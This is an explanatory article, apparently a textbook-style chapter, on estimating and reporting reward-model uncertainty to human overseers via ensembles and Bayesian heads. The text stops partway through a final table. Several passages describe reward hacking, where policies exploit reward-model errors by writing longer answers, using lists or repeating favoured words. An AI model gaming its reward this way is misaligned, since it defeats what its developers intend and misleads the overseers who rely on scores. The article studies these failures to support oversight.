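# Reporting Reward Model Uncertainty to Human Overseers

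## What a reward score leaves out, and which decisions need it

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the reward, which estimates how good people would judge the response to be. AI developers use reward models late in the training of a language model, when it can write fluent text but its answers still need to be made helpful and safe. The language model being trained, called the policy, generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes the high-scoring responses more likely. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

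A reward model usually returns a score with no indication of how reliable it is. The score for a response that closely resembles the training data looks the same as the score for a response unlike anything in it. This omission matters to overseers, meaning the people who rate responses, audit the reward model or decide whether a training run continues.

### Learning a score from pairs of responses

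Developers seldom ask raters for an absolute mark. They show a rater one prompt with two responses and record which of the two the rater prefers. To turn such choices into scores they need a rule that connects the two, and nearly all of them use the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. For responses A and B with rewards r(A) and r(B), it reads

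P(B preferred to A) = σ(r(B) − r(A)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73 and a lead of 3 gives 0.95.

*RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing uncertainty estimates on reward models, describes the standard training recipe. A pretrained language model is given an output layer that returns one number. For each labelled pair, the training loss is −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)), which is small when the preferred response scores much higher than the rejected one and large when it scores lower. If response B scores 0.5 higher than response A, the predicted probability that a rater prefers B is 0.62. The loss is then 0.47 if the rater chose B and 0.97 if the rater chose A. In the second case, the next update narrows the gap or reverses it. Training repeats this over tens of thousands of pairs,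 sometimes millions.

The loss depends only on the difference between two scores and requires no absolute scores, as Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) note in their survey, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*. The reward scale therefore has no natural zero point, which only becomes a problem when someone wants to put an error bar on a single score, such as 2.5.

### Training a policy against the score

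Developers could simply push the policy toward whatever the reward model scores highest. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual reason for holding back: the policy may exploit the reward model's errors. The standard objective therefore subtracts a cost for moving away from the starting model:

maximize the average of r(x, y) − β · KL(policy ‖ starting model),

where x is a prompt and y a response that the policy wrote to it. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence takes the policy's own responses and averages the logarithm of a ratio, namely each response's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the starting model. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy comes to favour responses that the starting model would rarely have written. The coefficient β sets the price. In practice the algorithm usually spreads the KL penalty over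 the individual tokens of a response and adds the reward at the end.

The penalty slows overoptimization, also known as reward hacking, but cannot rule it out. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes how it happens. Early in training, a high score goes along with real quality. Strong optimization then moves the policy toward kinds of response that were rare in the reward model's training data, where the score depends mostly on superficial features that happened to accompany quality, such as length or a confident tone. The reward keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls.

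*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) presents a toy model, small enough to solve exactly, in which the reward model overrates two bad outputs that are initially rare. As the KL penalty loosens, the true reward rises from 0.3085 to about 0.666, then drops to 0.398. In a variant where the reward model's largest error is on an output the policy already produces often, the true reward falls from the first step. A KL penalty gives little protection there because the policy can exploit the error while changing very little.

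Larger experiments show the same rise and fall. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton found in 2023 that true reward grows roughly with the square root of the KL divergence and then declines. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the turning point depends on the amount of preference data. In their theoretical model, the gain in true reward over the starting model cannot exceed

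s · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the permitted KL divergence, M the number of comparisons, s the standard deviation of true reward across responses, and p the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Whichever term inside the minimum is smaller sets the ceiling. Past that point, more optimization without more data gains nothing and risks a loss, so the permitted divergence should grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

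They tested the prediction by training small reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and picking the highest-scoring of up to 8,192 responses per prompt. For the smallest model, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak true reward, compared with 57.1% for M itself. Plain log M explained 99.0%, so the law's exact form is less certain than its main implication that more data helps slowly. The square root of log M rises by only about 40% as M grows 500-fold. A 70-billion-parameter reward model stood in for human judgment in these experiments, and the 2023 work used a similar stand-in. Aouad and colleagues leave testing their scaling law with human preferences to later research.

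Researchers disagree about how much weight the KL penalty deserves. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls it "a last-resort hedge" because it limits how far the policy can go wrong but doesn't correct the faulty reward. The same paper observes that several recent large training runs succeeded without any KL penalty. Those were mostly on reasoning tasks with rule-based rewards, where there is less to exploit. Whether or not a run uses the penalty, an overseer wants to know where the reward is wrong, and KL divergence is at best a rough guide to that because it measures distance from the starting model.

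OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's deployed models began to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, that reward scored outputs containing those words above outputs to the same problem without them. The personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, and the habit then spread to responses written without it. OpenAI learned of the problem from user and staff complaints. An uncertainty estimate probably would not have revealed it sooner, because a preference that consistent may show very little measurable uncertainty.

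### Reward models beside verifiers and AI judges

A scalar reward model, which returns only a number, is now one of several common sources of reward. For mathematics and code, developers prefer an automatic verifier, a program that checks the final answer or runs the tests. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, advises making tasks verifiable wherever possible, because a program returns the same score every time, takes almost no resources to run, and is harder to exploit than a learned approximation. For open-ended tasks, some developers use an AI judge, a language model that compares or grades responses in writing, often after long reasoning. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes a related method in which a rubric splits quality into explicit criteria, a judge assesses each one, and a formula combines the results into one number.

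Scalar reward models are still used because verifiers cover only part of what people want. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, trained the same 4-billion-parameter model on 5,000 prompts at a time and varied only the prompts and the source of reward. Training on mathematics prompts led to nearly the same score on a standard mathematics test with a verifier (79.8%) as with a reward model (78.8%). But on AlpacaEval, a conversation benchmark, the model reached a 61.2% win rate after training on chat prompts with a reward model, compared with 29.9% after training on mathematics prompts with a verifier. Another AI model judged those conversations, so the win rates reflect what AI raters prefer and are weaker evidence of what people prefer.

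AI judges are often more accurate than scalar reward models, but slower. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports results on the hard part of RM-Bench, which pits small differences of content against differences of style. A leading scalar reward model scored 46.6%, which is worse than guessing, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 78.9%. The judge can take many times longer per comparison because it has to write out its reasoning first. The technical report *GLM-5* (2026), on a large Chinese language model, describes a general training stage that combines rules, scalar reward models and generative ones (AI judges used as a source of reward). According to the report, the scalar models are efficient and low in variance but easier to hack, while the generative ones are more robust but noisier.

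Replacing a scalar reward model with a more robust AI judge still leaves the overseer with the problem of knowing when to trust the reward. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies for creative writing against AI judges. Judges that reasoned before answering were more accurate on a fixed test set, but judges that answered at once produced the better policy in seven of eight matched settings. When a policy was trained against one reasoning judge, its quality rating rose to 803, then fell to 501 by the end of the measured run. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so reasoning itself may not be the cause of the worse policies, and the quality ratings came from a larger AI judge.

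### One example and three decisions

The usual way to get at the missing information is to train several reward models on the same task and see where they disagree. Such a group is an ensemble. Suppose five members score two responses to one prompt:

| Member | Score of A | Score of B | B minus A | P(B preferred to A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 1.5 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 3.4 | 1.5 | 0.82 |
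| 3 | 2.0 | 0.9 | −1.1 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 2.2 | 3.8 | 1.6 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 0.8 | −1.0 | 0.27 |
| Mean | 2.0 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| Standard deviation | 0.16 | 1.51 | 1.42 | 0.31 |

An overseer who saw only the means would rank B above A. The full table shows that the members nearly agree about A but disagree sharply about B, and that only three of the five prefer B. How the overseer should interpret this depends on the decision.

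One decision is whether to flag a response for inspection because it may be out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the responses the reward model was trained on. This requires comparing the uncertainty on the response with the usual uncertainty on familiar responses. A standard deviation of 1.51 is alarming if familiar responses usually have one around 0.2, but unremarkable if they usually have one around 1.5. B's quality doesn't matter for this decision, because an excellent answer in an unusual format warrants a flag as much as a bad one.

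Deferral means passing a judgment to a person or a stronger AI judge. Whether to defer depends on how secure the order of A and B is. B's lead of 0.5 is small beside the spread of 1.42 in the difference, and two members reverse the order, so this pair is a good candidate for deferral. If B led by 6 with the same spread, no second opinion would be needed. The overseer also has to weigh the price of a second opinion against the harm of a wrong label, and the table gives neither.

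To decide whether to limit optimization, by stopping a training run or discounting rewards that look unreliable, an overseer needs to compare the responses the policy writes now with those that it or the starting model wrote earlier to the same prompts. If training moves the policy from responses like A to responses like B, the average reward rises by 0.5 even though two of the five members give lower rewards. This pattern across thousands of prompts would suggest that the gain is partly an artefact of the reward model, though a single prompt proves little. Errors at the top of the scale matter most here, because training pushes the policy there. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) shows this for idealized reward errors. When the reward model misranked the best responses, results looked acceptable at small KL divergence but collapsed as the divergence grew. When it ranked only the top tenth correctly,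 the policy still came close to the best achievable result. An average error rate over all responses can therefore mislead an overseer in either direction.

### Doubt that more data can remove, and doubt that it cannot

The five members disagree about the chance that a rater prefers B. Three put it at over 80%, and two put it near 25%. Their average is the 0.60 in the last column, but the average would also be 0.60 if all five put the chance at 60%. In that case, they would agree that raters lean slightly toward B and that many will choose A.

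Statisticians call the doubt behind the first situation epistemic uncertainty. It comes from limited training data, and more data could reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty remains because people disagree or labels are noisy. A standard identity, which *RewardUQ* applies to preferences, splits the total variance of a label into these two parts. The epistemic part is the variance of the members' probabilities, and the aleatoric part is the average of p(1 − p) across members, where p is one member's probability. For A and B, the epistemic part is 0.08 and the aleatoric part is 0.16, for a total of 0.24. If all five members' probabilities were 0.60, the total would still be 0.24, but all of it would be aleatoric.

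If the doubt is epistemic, labels on more pairs like this one would help settle which members are right, and a stronger judge might too. Xu and colleagues expect a stronger judge to help with epistemic doubt but to bring little improvement on aleatoric doubt, because people's preferences themselves differ. A judge that picks a winner on a pair that divides people may even do harm by hiding the disagreement. More labels on the same pair would measure the disagreement more precisely but wouldn't remove it. The useful information for an overseer is therefore that about six raters in ten prefer B.

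Label noise can be large even when the true scores are known exactly. In one experiment, Aouad and colleagues drew labels at random from the Bradley–Terry probabilities of their reference reward model, and 33.6% of the labels favored the response with the lower true score. Because the draws were random, even a perfect reward model could not have predicted which labels these would be.

The division between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty also depends on what the model assumes. Under Bradley–Terry, each response has a fixed true reward and only the rater's choice is random, so any doubt about the reward itself is epistemic. Some researchers instead add random noise to each response's reward, which makes some of that doubt aleatoric. Bradley–Terry also gives a preference probability of 0.5 both when every rater finds two responses equally good and when half the raters strongly prefer one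 and half strongly prefer the other. An overseer would want to treat these cases differently, and needs the individual raters' labels to tell them apart.

### Why a single score has no fixed spread

The standard deviations of 0.16 and 1.51 rest on an assumption that ordinary training does nothing to secure. Because the loss depends only on differences between responses to the same prompt, a member can add any constant to all its scores for that prompt and fit the labels exactly as well. Add 3 to both of member 3's scores and to both of member 5's:

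| Member | A before | B before | A after | B after | B minus A, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 3.4 | 1.9 | 3.4 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 5.0 | 3.9 | −1.1 |
| 4 | 2.2 | 3.8 | 2.2 | 3.8 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 3.8 | −1.0 |
| Standard deviation | 0.16 | 1.51 | 1.56 | 0.20 | 1.42 |

The change leaves every member's preference probabilities the same, but the members now appear to agree about B and disagree about A. An overseer who flags the more uncertain response would now flag A instead of B. A cautious overseer who subtracts one standard deviation from each response's score would have ranked A first before the change (1.84 against 0.99) but would rank B first after it (3.50 against 1.64).

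Xu and colleagues, whose system sends uncertain comparisons to a stronger judge, object to uncertainty estimates for single responses. They point out that even infinite preference data would not determine the constant a reward model adds to its scores for each prompt. High variance across an ensemble could therefore reflect real doubt, or it could mean that the members reached equivalent solutions with different constants. This matters only when someone interprets the variance. It goes unnoticed in ordinary RLHF because raising the score of every response to a prompt by the same amount changes neither which response scores best nor which policy the KL-penalized objective favours.

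One remedy is to centre the scores so that all members share a zero point. *RewardUQ* does this with a term in the training loss that pulls each member's scores toward zero. The term acts on training prompts, so the zero points may not coincide on unfamiliar kinds of prompt. An overseer can also centre the scores afterwards, by subtracting each member's average over all the responses to a prompt. This removes the constants completely, but it needs a good number of responses. With only A and B to average over, both have a spread of 0.71, half the spread of their difference, and the overseer can't tell which of the two caused the disagreement.

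The other remedy is to estimate uncertainty about the difference between two responses' scores instead of about each score alone. That difference has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1.42 in both versions of the table, because it depends only on what preferences can determine. It is all the overseer needs for deferral. It also works for limiting optimization if each new response is paired with an earlier response to the same prompt. Flagging is harder because a lone response has no partner. The overseer must either supply one, such as a response from the starting model, or use centred scores and accept that part of the measured spread may come from the zero points.

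## Estimating uncertainty with an ensemble

Most attempts to estimate the uncertainty of a reward score use an ensemble like the one that scored responses A and B. Its members all estimate the same quantity, so where their scores differ, at least some of them must be wrong. The arithmetic is simple, and most of the difficulty is in training members that make different mistakes.

### From member scores to a mean and a spread

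A developer trains K reward models on preference data, changing something between the runs, such as the random seed, and then centres their scores. For one response with centred scores r₁, …, r_K, the ensemble's mean and standard deviation are

m = (r₁ + … + r_K) / K and s = √( Σ (r_k − m)² / (K − 1) ).

To compare two responses, the developer subtracts one score from the other within each member and applies the same formulas to the K differences. For B minus A, the differences are 1.5, 1.5, −1.1, 1.6 and −1.0, and their mean is 0.5. The squared distances from that mean add up to 8.02. Dividing by K − 1, which is 4, gives a variance of 2.005 and a standard deviation of 1.42. Some papers divide by K instead, which would give a standard deviation of 1.27.

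The result depends on whether each member's two scores are subtracted before the spread is measured. *RewardUQ* measures the spread first, putting an interval around each response's score and then finding the largest and smallest differences between scores in the two intervals. With intervals of one standard deviation each way, the probability that a rater prefers B lies between 0.24 and 0.90. Subtracting first gives a narrower range, 0.29 to 0.87, because shifts common to both of a member's scores cancel.

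There are also two ways to get a single preference probability. Converting the mean difference of 0.5 gives 0.62, while converting each member's difference and averaging the results gives 0.60. The gap can be much larger. If one member scored B higher by 6 and another scored it lower by 2, the mean difference of 2 would convert to 0.88, but the two probabilities would average only 0.56. The average probability is safer to show an overseer, because one member with an extreme score can dominate the mean difference.

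A mean and a standard deviation still don't show that the members split three to two, or that none of them estimates a difference near 0.5. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) illustrates a similar case, in which eight of ten members score a suspect response highly and two score it low. With so few members, an overseer can look at all the scores.

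### Making the members differ

Identical training runs would produce identical members, so the developer has to vary something. That choice determines what resources the ensemble needs and which errors can show up as disagreement. *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compares the parameter counts of three designs. The table extends that comparison. In it, M is the size of the underlying language model (the backbone), H is the size of the output layer (the head) that turns the backbone's features into a score, and P is the size of an adapter, a small add-on to the backbone.

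| What differs between members | Parameters to store | Training needed | Errors that can show up as disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining seed | K(M + H) | K pretraining runs and K fine-tuning runs | Errors that depend on what a model happened to learn in pretraining or fine-tuning |
| Fine-tuning seed | K(M + H) | K fine-tuning runs | Errors that depend on the random starting head or the order of the data |
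| Resampled preference data | K(M + H) | K fine-tuning runs | Errors that depend on a small number of labels |
| Low-rank adapters | M + K(H + P) | K small fine-tuning runs | Errors that depend on fine-tuning, if the adapters end up different enough |
| Small heads on a shared backbone | M + KH | One run | Errors in how a head weighs the backbone's features, but not errors in the features |

Five full models with 7 billion parameters each have 35 billion parameters in total. Five linear heads add only about 20,000 parameters to a single 7-billion-parameter backbone. Adapters are often less than 1% of the model's size, so five of them bring the total to at most about 7.35 billion. Adapters take more computing time than heads, because each adapter changes the backbone's inner layers and needs its own pass through it, while the heads share one pass. Zhang and colleagues used three members with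 a 7-billion-parameter backbone and could not run the full-model version during reinforcement learning, because that required loading several reward models at once.

A low-rank adapter (LoRA) leaves a large weight matrix fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices to it. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, an adapter of rank 8 has 65,536 parameters, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix. One of the thin matrices starts at zero, so all ensemble members begin with the same backbone, and training may not move them far apart. In *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that plain LoRA ensembles estimated uncertainty poorly and suspected that the members were too alike. To make the members more diverse, they stacked the adapter matrices and added a term to the training loss that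 favours stacks whose rows point in many directions.

This makes the adapters different, but it doesn't guarantee that they make different mistakes. The loss that Zhai and colleagues use also fits only the members' average score to the preference labels, so members can disagree about a training pair without increasing the loss. How much their scores spread then depends partly on the weight the developer gives the diversity term.

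Shared heads need the least compute of any ensemble design, but their main weakness is that they all use the same features. If the backbone represents a false but fluent answer and a true one in almost the same way, no head can tell them apart, and the heads will agree. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026), a study of models that predict a robot's movements, compared five heads on one backbone with five separate models. The separate models improved the ratio of error to spread by a factor of 1.8 on 20 test trajectories. But they also had 3.5 times as many parameters, and the experiment was too small to confirm a gain at equal size.

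Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) found in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* that a policy trained against a reward model with three linear heads did about as well as one trained against three full reward models. This doesn't show that the spread of the heads' scores tracked error as well as the spread of the full models' scores. According to *RewardUQ*, heads on a frozen backbone work considerably better when the backbone comes from a model that has already learned to predict preferences, while adapter ensembles depend less on the starting model.

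Design choices also set the scale of the spread. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) shows this for a linear model. Where the training data leave the prediction open, members disagree only because their starting weights were random. Doubling the scale of those weights quadruples the variance, even with the same data. *RewardUQ* deliberately preserves some of this randomness with a loss term that keeps each head near its random starting weights. An overseer therefore can't compare standard deviations from different ensembles.

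### How much five members can reveal about the spread

The five members are a sample of those the same procedure could have produced, so the spread calculated from them is uncertain. Hahami and colleagues note that for Gaussian scores, the relative error of the variance calculated from K members is about √(2/(K − 1)), which is 71% for five members. Over the usual range of ensemble sizes, the error falls from 100% with three members to 47% with ten. Reducing it to 10% would take 201 members.

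A 95% interval for the true standard deviation of the difference between A and B runs from 0.85 to 4.07. Even this interval assumes that the differences are Gaussian, which the three-to-two split makes doubtful.

Errors of this size affect which responses get flagged. Suppose every familiar response has a true spread of 1, every unfamiliar one has a true spread of 2, and the overseer flags any response whose measured spread exceeds 1.5. With five members and Gaussian scores, the overseer would flag about 6% of the familiar responses and miss about 31% of the unfamiliar ones by chance alone. Averaging over many responses reduces this noise, but less than an overseer might expect, because the same five members score every response and one odd member distorts all the measurements.

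Adding members makes the estimate of the spread more stable but doesn't reduce the spread. It does make the mean more precise. The mean's standard error is s/√K, or 0.63 for the difference between A and B. This is a measure of how far the mean may be from the mean of an infinitely large ensemble. The mean can be much further from the truth, because all members share some errors.

### Tests on language reward models

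If sampling noise were the main weakness, larger ensembles would fix it. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) tried ensembles of up to 42 members. For each member, they copied the same pretrained language model, attached a randomly initialized output layer and fine-tuned the whole network on comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. They also resampled the data separately for each member by randomly giving each comparison a weight of 0 or 2.

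Measuring error requires a known right answer. Gleave and Irving therefore trained one reward model on all the human labels, treated its preference probabilities as the truth, and drew new labels from them to train the ensembles. For each comparison they recorded the members' disagreement, measured as the variance of their probabilities, and the distance between the ensemble's prediction and the truth. The rank correlation between the two was 0.25 with three members and 0.36 with 42, so disagreement accounted for at best about 13% of the variation in error. Resampling the data made no significant difference.

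Even a perfect uncertainty estimate would not reach a correlation of 1, because it predicts the typical size of an error, not the size of each one. But 0.36 is low, and sampling noise can't be the main reason, because with 42 members the variance has a relative error of only 22% by the formula.

Gleave and Irving also tested a practical use, active learning, in which the model is used to choose the comparisons that people will label. Their 417-million-parameter reward model could receive 4,096 labels, each for the comparison judged most informative out of 16 random ones. Choosing the comparison with the most disagreement produced a reward model no better than choosing at random. Two other selection rules did no better.

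Yet the ensemble's average probabilities were well calibrated: predictions of 70% came true about 70% of the time. The ensemble could estimate how likely a rater was to prefer a summary but was poor at separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. Gleave and Irving suspected that the members were too similar because they all came from one pretrained model. They tested only one summarization task and models of at most 1.3 billion parameters, so results might differ for larger models or broader tasks.

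Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested that suspicion in *Helping or Herding?* by varying the pretraining seed as well. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, and fine-tuned each model with five seeds, giving 25 reward models for every task and size.

The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on data like the training data. The largest ones averaged 71.4% on Reddit summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. They diverged on less familiar data, where two reward models with different pretraining seeds disagreed about the best of 16 responses more than half the time. Reward models that shared a pretraining seed tended to score each other's chosen responses too highly, so an ensemble with only one pretraining seed would have missed some of these errors.

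Eisenstein and colleagues then used ensembles of five reward models to pick the best of many candidate summaries. The picks beat the starting model's summaries 90% of the time when the ensemble members had different pretraining seeds, and 87.3% of the time when they differed only in fine-tuning. Single reward models averaged 85.3%. The judge, a larger reward model trained on the same human labels, may have shared some of the ensemble's errors. With PaLM 2, a language model that had not seen those labels, as the judge, ensembles still outperformed single reward models, but more reward hacking appeared during reinforcement learning.

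Some errors survived in every ensemble. Policies trained for helpfulness learned to answer in lists. About 8% of responses in the preference data were lists, preferred and rejected alike, but the share rose to roughly 50% in policies trained against the ensemble and against three of its members. Policies trained for summary quality wrote summaries twice as long, and those trained for factual accuracy wrote short summaries that left out numbers. In each case, all the ensemble members scored the changed outputs higher.

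Eisenstein and colleagues attribute this to distance from the training data. When comparisons resemble those in training, the members have learned from the labels to give similar answers, so the remaining disagreement is informative. On comparisons far from the training data, all the members may make the same error because they extrapolate the same pattern. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) reports that disagreement also becomes less informative in models that predict how an environment will change. Disagreement among five of these models had a rank correlation of 0.678 with error in situations like those in training, and 0.027 when the actions were random.

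### Why disagreement misses shared errors

Pretraining is one source of shared error. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) finds that reward models built on Llama and on Gemma, two families of open language models, favour systematically different values, even when the source and amount of preference data are the same. Five members built on Llama would probably share Llama's bias. Adding members built on Gemma could reveal some of that bias as disagreement, but would not reveal biases that both families share or that come from the labels.

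Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, make the limit exact. Write member k's error on a response as c + u_k, where c is common to all members and u_k is its own. If these parts are independent, then

variance of the mean's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/K,
expected variance between members = Var(u).

The common error is missing from the second line. More members shrink Var(u)/K but leave Var(c) as it was.

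No calculation on the ensemble's scores can detect an error that all its members share. Suppose all five members add 2 points to B because it is a list, but raters don't care about lists. The true difference is then −1.5 instead of 0.5, but the table would be identical if raters did value lists at 2 points. To tell the two cases apart, an overseer needs evidence from outside the ensemble.

Afrin and Shihab also express shared error as an effective number of members. If ρ is the average correlation between the members' errors, then

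effective number = K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ).

Afrin and Shihab estimated that a panel of four reward models from more than one model family was equivalent to about 1.5 independent members. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56 between the members' errors, at which even an infinite ensemble would be equivalent to only 1.8 independent members. The true number may be higher, because they measured errors against another learned judge, and they prove that independent noise in such a judge looks exactly like an error that all members share.

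In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove a result about a policy that exactly maximizes an ensemble's mean reward minus a KL penalty. Suppose the ensemble's n reward models come from independent runs of the same procedure, and let r̄ be the average reward over infinitely many such runs. As n grows, the policy's expected true reward approaches that of the policy that maximizes r̄ minus the same penalty, with a gap that shrinks like 1/√n. If r̄ equals the true reward, the policy approaches the best result possible at that penalty. But if r̄ overvalues lists, for example, a larger ensemble leads more reliably to a policy that overuses them.

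The proof first shows that the mean of n independent rewards differs from r̄ by an amount that shrinks like 1/√n. It then shows that a small change in reward can change the resulting policy's true reward by at most a constant multiple of that change. The constant can be very large when the penalty is weak. With rewards between −3 and 3, its worst-case value is about 400 at β = 1 and about 326,000 at β = 0.5. The theorem therefore gives the limit that a large ensemble approaches but doesn't guarantee that five members will get close to it. Monteiro Paes and colleagues did not test ensembles experimentally, though their result is consistent with the shared errors that Eisenstein and colleagues observed.

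### What an overseer can conclude from agreement

Disagreement is stronger evidence of error than agreement is of accuracy. Whatever the true difference between A and B is, the five members' root-mean-square error is at least 1.27, because no single value has a smaller root-mean-square distance from their five answers. The mean could still be right by luck, but an overseer can be sure that the individual members are unreliable on this pair. If all five scores were identical, they could still be wrong by any amount.

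When ensemble members agree on a score, it probably doesn't depend much on whatever the developer varied between them. If the members differ only in their fine-tuning seeds, another seed would probably give a similar score, but a different base model might not. An overseer therefore needs to know how the developer built the ensemble to interpret agreement. Agreement means much less among five heads on one backbone than among five separately pretrained models, and it doesn't show that people would agree in either case.

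An overseer with a limited number of human labels should use some of them on randomly chosen pairs on which the ensemble members agree, especially pairs that include responses the policy has only recently learned to write. Labeling only the pairs on which members disagree would never uncover an error that all members share. If raters often reject the ensemble's choice on the pairs where members agree, the members share an error that doesn't show up in the spread of their scores.

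## Estimating uncertainty with a Bayesian head

A Bayesian head estimates uncertainty from one trained reward model instead of several. It measures how far the weights in the model's final layer could move before they fit the preference data noticeably worse. A score is uncertain if it depends heavily on weights that could move a long way.

### From an embedding to a distribution over scores

The backbone turns a prompt and a response into a list of numbers, the embedding z. In a 7-billion-parameter model this list often has 4,096 entries. A linear head multiplies each entry by a weight and adds up the results, so the score is r = θᵀz, where θ is the list of weights. A Bayesian head keeps the backbone fixed and treats only θ as uncertain.

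The derivation in *RewardUQ* starts from a prior, a distribution that describes θ before any labels arrive. The usual prior is a Gaussian with mean zero and variance 1/λ for every weight, so a large λ makes large weights implausible.

Write d for the embedding of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. Under Bradley–Terry, the label on that pair had probability σ(θᵀd). Multiplying the prior by the probabilities of all the labels gives the posterior, the distribution of θ given the data. Apart from a constant, its negative logarithm is

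L(θ) = Σ −log σ(θᵀdᵢ) + (λ/2)‖θ‖².

The sum is the ordinary reward-model loss, and the last term is a standard penalty on large weights. Ordinary training with that penalty therefore finds the most probable weights, θ*.

The posterior has no simple formula, so the Laplace approximation replaces it with a Gaussian fitted around θ*. The slope of L is zero there, which leaves the curvature as the first thing that matters:

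L(θ) ≈ L(θ*) + ½(θ − θ*)ᵀH(θ − θ*), where H = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)dᵢdᵢᵀ + λI

and pᵢ is the probability that the trained model gives to label i. A distribution whose negative logarithm is quadratic is a Gaussian, here with mean θ* and covariance H⁻¹. The score θᵀz is a weighted sum of Gaussian weights, so it is Gaussian too. Its mean is θ*ᵀz and its standard deviation is

u = √(zᵀH⁻¹z).

The mean is the score the reward model would have given anyway, so reporting u alongside it changes no rankings. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) adds the uncertainty estimate to a finished reward model without altering the training procedure. The estimate covers only the final layer because H grows with the square of the number of weights. H has 16.8 million entries for a head with 4,096 weights, which take up less than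 100 megabytes, but would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ for a model with 7 billion weights.

### What the curvature matrix records

Each labelled pair adds curvature to H only along the direction in which its two embeddings differ, so H shows which directions of embedding space the preference data covered and how heavily.

Take an embedding with only two entries, and suppose the first reflects how polite a response is and the second how technical. Response A has z = (1, 0), response B has z = (0, 1), and the trained weights are 2.0 and 2.5, so A and B get the same scores as their ensemble means in the earlier example. The training data contain 943 pairs that differ by one unit of politeness and 43 that differ by one unit of technicality. Each politeness pair adds 0.105 to H and each technicality pair adds 0.070. With λ = 1, the result is H = diag(100, 4), a matrix with 100 and 4 on its diagonal and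 zeros elsewhere. Then

u(A) = √(1/100) = 0.1 and u(B) = √(1/4) = 0.5.

B's score is five times as uncertain because the data contain far fewer comparisons of technicality. Using the difference between the two embeddings in place of z gives the uncertainty of the difference between the two scores, √(1/100 + 1/4) = 0.51.

An overseer can use this to calculate the probability that the ranking is wrong. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives the posterior probability that a score difference has the wrong sign as Φ(−|difference|/u), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. B scores 0.5 higher than A, so the probability that A deserves the higher score is 16%.

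This figure covers only epistemic uncertainty. If raters had split evenly on the 43 technicality pairs, each pair would have added 0.25 to H instead of 0.070, and u for B would have fallen from 0.5 to 0.29. It falls because a label on an evenly balanced pair is more informative about the weights than a label the model could already predict. A small u means that the data constrain the weights tightly, which can happen even when raters disagree. A large u means that many different reward functions fit the same preferences. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025), a framework for auditing language models, makes measuring this ambiguity the first stage of an audit.

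The missing zero point also affects the Bayesian head's uncertainty. The embedding could have a third entry that reflects only the prompt's topic and so is the same for every response to that prompt. This entry cancels in every d, so the data never add curvature to it and its entry in H stays at λ = 1. If the third entry is 1 for this prompt, the uncertainty of A's score rises from 0.1 to 1.0, while the uncertainty of the difference between A and B stays at 0.51. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* centres a single response's score by subtracting the average embedding of several responses to the same prompt.

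### Variants and their costs

The linear head treats the backbone as exact. Several related methods relax this or change how uncertainty grows with distance from the data.

| Method | Source of the spread | Work after training | Work for each new score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian linear head | Final-layer weights | One pass over the preference data to build H | One pass through the model and a small matrix product |
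| Laplace over adapters | Low-rank adapter weights | One pass over the data, with gradients | One pass and a gradient |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Randomly switched-off features | None | Often 10 or 20 repetitions of every layer after the first dropout |
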